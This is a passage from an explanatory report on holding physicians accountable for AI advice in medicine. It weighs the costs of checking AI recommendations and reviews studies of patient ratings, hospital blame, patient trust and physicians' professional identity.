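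Explanations have done better with specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with a system's predictions alone and 82.7% when it also gave explanations like a dermatologist's. (Accuracy here is the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless moles identified correctly.) The gain was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. A dermatologist can see whether a mole's border really is irregular, so she is better placed than most to reject a wrong reason supplied by the system.

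### Scoring reasons under accountability

None of these participants had to defend a diagnosis to anyone. Accountability could make borrowed reasons less common if physicians expect a colleague to ask what they saw for themselves. It could equally make them more common, because a physician who needs a reason can take the one on the screen. In the study by Chang and colleagues, forecasters who had to answer for their process wrote more persuasive reasons but did not forecast better, which suggests that the second possibility is worth taking seriously.

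No published experiment seems to have scored the quality of physicians' reasons under different levels of accountability for AI advice. Xu and colleagues varied explanations with skin images, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues did so with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Liu and Wu varied responsibility but did not score physicians' reasons. Graders in the Pakistani trial scored the evidence physicians gave for and against each diagnosis, but the trial did not vary accountability.

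Researchers could directly measure how much physicians borrow from the AI's explanations by planting a false finding in some of them, such as a fever in a patient whose temperature was normal, and counting how often it appeared in physicians' notes. If accountable physicians wrote longer and more specific notes but repeated the false finding as often as other physicians, accountability would have improved only the wording.

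Scores for the other features would be less reliable. In the skin study, three dermatologists rated the AI's explanations for correctness and for how much they supported a diagnosis. Their agreement was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for support, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If raters agree no better about physicians' notes, a study would need several raters per note and many notes to detect a modest improvement.

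## Effects on patient outcomes and on satisfaction

A physician who checks AI advice more carefully will probably overrule it more often, and some of the advice she overrules will be right. Suppose an AI system makes recommendations for 100 patients and 10 of them are wrong. If the physician accepts them all, 10 patients get the wrong care. If extra checking leads her to correct five of the wrong recommendations but replace six right ones with wrong decisions, 11 patients do, even though she caught half of the system's errors.

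### When more checking leaves patients worse off

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those that checking corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that checking leads the physician to reject. Checking reduces the number of mistakes when

e × h > (1 − e) × f

In the example, h is 50% and f is 6 out of 90, or about 6.7%. At those rates, checking breaks even when the system is wrong 11.8% of the time. The table shows what happens if the system changes and the physician's checking stays the same.

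| Wrong recommendations per 100 | Corrected | Right ones rejected | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.3 | +4.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | −3.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.6 | −6.1 |

As the system improves, physicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations that they could wrongly reject. If the system is right 99% of the time, a physician who catches half its errors has to reject fewer than about one in 200 correct recommendations to do more good than harm. A better system's errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower h.

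Counting mistakes gives them equal weight, but they rarely do equal harm. If the five corrected errors were missed cancers and the six wrongly rejected recommendations led only to an extra scan, patients would be much better off. In this example, checking benefits patients overall if correcting an error prevents more than 1.2 times the harm that rejecting a correct recommendation causes. The physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, checking like that would help only when more than about a quarter of the recommendations were unsafe. Equal harm is unlikely, though, because a drug dose that is far too high can kill.

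Checking also takes time. At two minutes per recommendation, the physician in the example spends 200 minutes to correct five errors, or 40 minutes per error. With the 99% accurate system, she spends 400 minutes per error. She could have used 200 minutes for 13 15-minute appointments, so other patients may be worse off. Extra tests add to the burden because their false alarms lead to further investigations.

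Some radiologists already describe drawbacks like these. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. One radiologist said they read scans the same way as before and saved no time with AI. Others said the software marked many areas that weren't cancer, and physicians worried that these false alarms would lead to more investigations. These are the impressions of a few physicians, and the researchers didn't measure how long they took to read scans.

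The balance improves if the physician checks the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose she can pick out 20 doubtful recommendations that include eight of the ten errors. With the same skill as before, she corrects four errors and wrongly rejects an average of 0.8 correct recommendations. The net gain is about three correct decisions, and checking takes her 40 minutes instead of 200. Reminding her that she will answer for every case does not help her find those 20, and could spread her attention more thinly.

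### How far the measures are from patients' health

None of the accountability experiments described so far measured whether patients recovered faster, had fewer complications or lived longer. The closest studies measured something that comes before these outcomes, and some did not vary accountability.

| Study | What it measured | What separates this from patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wu's experiment | Correct diagnoses of written cases | No real patient, and a better diagnosis may not change the treatment |
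| Antibiotic trial by Meeker and colleagues | Unnecessary prescriptions | It involved no AI, and most of these patients would recover either way |
| Intensive care simulation | Unsafe doses stopped | Simulated patients, and no variation in accountability |
| Swedish screening trial | Cancers found | Some would never have caused harm, and accountability did not vary |

Finding more disease doesn't always benefit patients. A urologist interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues described having to explain to a patient that he has prostate cancer but that doctors will not treat it, because it is safe to monitor. If more careful checking found more such cancers, the detection rate would rise, but patients would benefit little and would face worry and repeated scans.

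Effects on patient outcomes also tend to be smaller than effects on diagnosis. Suppose a prompt like the one in Liu and Wu's dynamic arm added 12.5 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. If the new diagnosis changed the treatment in 40% of those cases, five patients would get different care. If the change helped half of them, 2.5 patients in 100 would be better off.

A trial would have to be large to detect such a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 10% to 7.5%, researchers would need about 2,000 patients in each group. They might need twice as many if they assigned physicians rather than patients to the groups, since patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes. Liu and Wu needed only 24 physicians and ten written cases per arm to detect a difference in accuracy. This helps explain why researchers so often measure accuracy but not patient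 outcomes, and why a real benefit to patients could go unmeasured.

### How people rate a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Patients usually can't tell whether a diagnosis was right, at least at first, so their satisfaction depends on what they can see. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) tested how people react when they see that the radiologist and the AI disagree. The study asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan and randomly assigned each of them to one of four reports.

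In three of the reports, the radiologist found a 7 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months. In one of these the radiologist worked alone, in another the radiologist agreed with the AI, and in the third the AI reported a 9 mm nodule, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended an immediate PET-CT scan. The fourth report swapped the radiologist's and the AI's findings, so the radiologist recommended the immediate scan and the AI recommended waiting. Participants then rated the radiologist and chose which follow-up they would have.

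| Report | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Would recommend the radiologist (1–10) | Overall rating (1–10) | Chose the follow-up the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 7.24 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.40 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 6.47 | 6.82 | 47.9% |

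Radiologists who advised less testing than the AI were rated lower on every measure than a radiologist who worked alone and gave the same finding and advice, so only the AI's contrary opinion could have lowered their ratings. Radiologists who advised more testing than the AI were not rated lower overall, and those who agreed with it were not rated significantly higher.

Participants did not know whether the radiologist or the AI was right, so a radiologist who had compared the image with last year's and correctly dismissed a false alarm would have received the same low ratings as one who had carelessly missed a tumour. Correctly dismissing false alarms is one of the main ways scrutiny can help patients, so better decisions could make patients less satisfied. Madanay and colleagues suggest that clinicians may feel compelled to agree with the AI or to recommend more than it does, which could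 lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. Holding radiologists accountable through patient ratings would strengthen that pressure, adding to the legal reasons for defensive testing.

Reactions to extra testing also depended on how much care participants generally want. About 40% said they prefer to do everything possible about their health ("maximizers"), and 19% said they prefer to do only what is necessary ("minimizers"). Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed more with the radiologist who advised extra testing (by 0.82 points on the six-point scale), and minimizers agreed less (by 0.43 points). There was no overall penalty for extra testing partly because these opposite reactions cancelled out.

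When the radiologist advised waiting and the AI did not, minimizers did not agree with the radiologist significantly more than people in between did, though they might have been expected to. Madanay and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Minimizers may have thought the AI was more accurate, or the AI's mention of a higher cancer risk may have frightened them out of their usual preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Fear of cancer mattered to many participants, since 37% of those who saw only the radiologist's report chose the immediate PET-CT scan although nobody had recommended it.

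The participants were a cross-section of US adults rather than the heavy smokers who usually have this scan, and none of them was waiting for a real result. The study's main outcome was agreement with the recommendation, and comparisons of how participants rated the radiologist were exploratory. Radiologists also rarely meet their patients, whereas a family doctor who has known someone for ten years might be able to disagree with an AI without losing that person's confidence, especially if she explained why.

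### Blame after an error

Blame, unlike dissatisfaction, depends on something having gone wrong. In the first of two studies in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues compared how people reacted to a hospital when a patient's injury involved AI, a physician or both. People held the hospital more responsible, and said they were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a physician was. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes the paper.

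The other study varied how the physician and the AI worked together:

- In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has only a limited oversight role.
- In sequential collaboration, the AI produces an output and the physician then reviews it or builds on it.
- In interactive collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and actively combines it with the AI's input.

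When the collaboration was interactive, people held the hospital significantly less responsible and said they were less likely to complain. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were also more comfortable with AI when physicians clearly reviewed, interpreted and validated its recommendations.

This seems to conflict with the juror experiments, in which following the AI's advice generally made a physician's decision look more reasonable. But those experiments compared physicians who followed AI with physicians who overruled it, while Choi and colleagues compared injuries that involved AI with injuries that didn't, and asked about the hospital rather than the physician. A hospital could be blamed more for using AI at all, even if its physicians are blamed less when they agree with it. Hospitals and physicians would then have different reasons to want a say in how they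 use the system.

The results also suggest that people care about how a decision was made even when the patient was harmed. This gives hospitals a good reason to have physicians examine AI advice properly, and a reason to advertise that they do. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. But if physicians have only 30 seconds per scan, a leaflet describing close collaboration could reduce complaints without preventing any injuries. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that accountability has made care safer.

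Injured patients may also act differently from how people say they would after an imagined injury. Suing takes money and years of effort, and a patient may never learn that the hospital used AI.

### Satisfied patients who hesitate about AI

Satisfaction is a patient's judgement of care already received, while trust is an expectation about future care. The survey by Koshmanova and colleagues shows how much the two can differ in the same people. The 51 respondents, who had localized prostate cancer and an average age of 67, read about an AI tool that combines blood tests, medical history and an MRI scan to assess whether a patient needs a biopsy.

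About 90% of the patients rated their previous healthcare as good or very good, and 86% agreed that healthcare institutions provide the best quality of care. Most (71%) also agreed that AI can improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer. But only 45% wanted such tools in their own care, while another 45% were uncertain and 10% did not want them, a hesitation that questions about satisfaction alone would not have revealed.

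Only four respondents said that their own diagnosis had involved AI, and 12 didn't know, so few could have been satisfied or dissatisfied with AI itself. Unless hospitals tell patients when they use AI, satisfaction scores can't measure what patients think of it. Some patients interviewed did not want to know. One compared the physician to a plumber, whose choice of tools is his own business, but another patient wanted the physician to say when AI had influenced his opinion.

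Among the 28 respondents who were uncertain or unwilling, about half rated accountability as a high concern, and slightly more gave that rating to losing human contact. In later interviews and focus groups, 16 patients consistently wanted a physician to be responsible for the decision. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were also more willing to accept a physician's mistake than an AI's. Koshmanova and colleagues think this was more because a physician can explain and justify a decision than because patients considered physicians more accurate.

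Patients may therefore value having someone accountable for a decision, whether or not that leads to more careful checking. Measures of accuracy would not detect this possible benefit. The evidence is thin, though. All the patients came from one university hospital, and some took part after a urologist phoned them. People who agree to such a request may trust physicians more than most. The study also recorded patients' preferences without comparing their satisfaction under different arrangements.

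Surveys in the United States show less confidence. In *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*, Malcom reports that 65.8% of adults surveyed had low trust in their healthcare system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to ensure an AI tool would not harm them. Those who trusted their healthcare system more overall were more likely to believe it would protect them. This suggests that views about AI partly reflect views about the institution, although the Belgian patients had high trust in institutions and still had doubts about AI.

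Merely mentioning AI can make people think less of a physician. OPEN MINDS's *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* describes a study in which 1,276 US adults saw invented advertisements for physicians. They rated physicians whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. Yet in the lung scan experiment, a radiologist who agreed with an AI got about the same ratings as one who worked alone. This may be because the lung scan reports showed the radiologist's own finding beside the AI's, whereas people who see an advertisement have to guess how much of the work the physician still does.

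### Signatures, explanations and professional identity

Accountability may also benefit or harm physicians. One possible harm is to their professional identity, which is how they define themselves through their work. This identity rests largely on expertise, autonomy and status, so a system that monitors their decisions, or seems to make their knowledge less necessary, can threaten it.

Sophia Ackerhans and colleagues tested this in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the German experiment with a fictitious sepsis system. The system estimated a patient's risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers varied the signature that made the user accountable, the explanation of the risk score, and how specific the system's advice was. The system gave either preventive steps, such as changing a catheter, with a link to the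 national guideline, or only a general call for prevention. They called this difference the depth of integration into the clinical workflow. The three features gave eight versions, and between 24 and 45 people saw each one.

Participants rated their trust in the system and the threat to their professional identity on five-point scales. One statement about threat was that using the system "reduces my control over clinical decisions". The table gives the estimated effect of each feature in points.

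| Feature | Effect on trust | Effect on identity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the score | 0.508 (P < 0.001) | 0.351 (P = 0.02) |
| Specific treatment advice | 0.262 (P = 0.009) | −0.072 (P = 0.54) |
| Required signature | 0.024 (P = 0.81) | 0.339 (P = 0.004) |

Explanations raised trust, and people who trusted the system more felt slightly less threatened, but explanations also seemed to increase the feeling of threat directly. Ackerhans and colleagues had predicted this increase because explanations also show how much of a physician's work the system can do.

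The statistical model for threat allowed the effect of an explanation to depend on the other two features, so the figure for the signature normally applies to participants who saw no explanation. Across all participants, the correlation between the signature and threat was 0.122, which corresponds to a difference of only about 0.17 points. Having to sign may therefore have bothered people mainly when they couldn't see where the score came from. Similarly, the 0.351 for explanations normally applies to the version with neither specific advice nor a signature. The estimated overall effect of explanations on threat was 0.065 and not statistically significant (P = 0.43).

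Perceived threat was also low. It averaged 1.9 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement, so most participants did not feel that the system threatened them. The features, trust and personal characteristics together explained about 7% of the variation in threat.

Almost all the participants were medical students. Most had at least three years of bedside experience, but students have less autonomy to lose than consultants and less practice in signing for decisions. The researchers mention a study of electronic prescribing in which signature requirements frustrated prescribers at first but became less of a barrier over time. Participants in the present study completed only one questionnaire, which took about 15 minutes, so it could not show whether the same would happen here.

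The experiment also did not measure decisions, so it is unclear whether a signature makes physicians more careful, even if they find it unpleasant. Higher trust is not clearly a benefit either, since trusting a wrong risk score more leaves both the physician and her patient worse off.

A threat to identity is also different from dissatisfaction with the job. To learn whether accountability makes physicians more or less satisfied, researchers would have to follow them for months and measure outcomes such as burnout, overtime and the wish to leave. Participants in Liu and Wu's experiment rated mental effort and collaboration after about ten minutes of work. The Belgian interviews at least involved practising physicians, most of whom had used AI. They accepted that they were responsible, but some resented having to answer for software they could not control. One radiologist thought the software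 was "not worth the money" if physicians still had to supervise everything and bear the responsibility.

Ackerhans and colleagues recommend that systems avoid demanding this kind of accountability where possible, and that clear standards and laws relieve individual physicians of the duty to validate AI advice. The radiologist would probably welcome this, but the patients in the same Belgian study wanted an identifiable physician to answer for the decision. If physicians feel threatened by signing mainly when the system gives no reasons, a hospital might satisfy both the radiologist and the patients by keeping the signature and showing which data produced the score.
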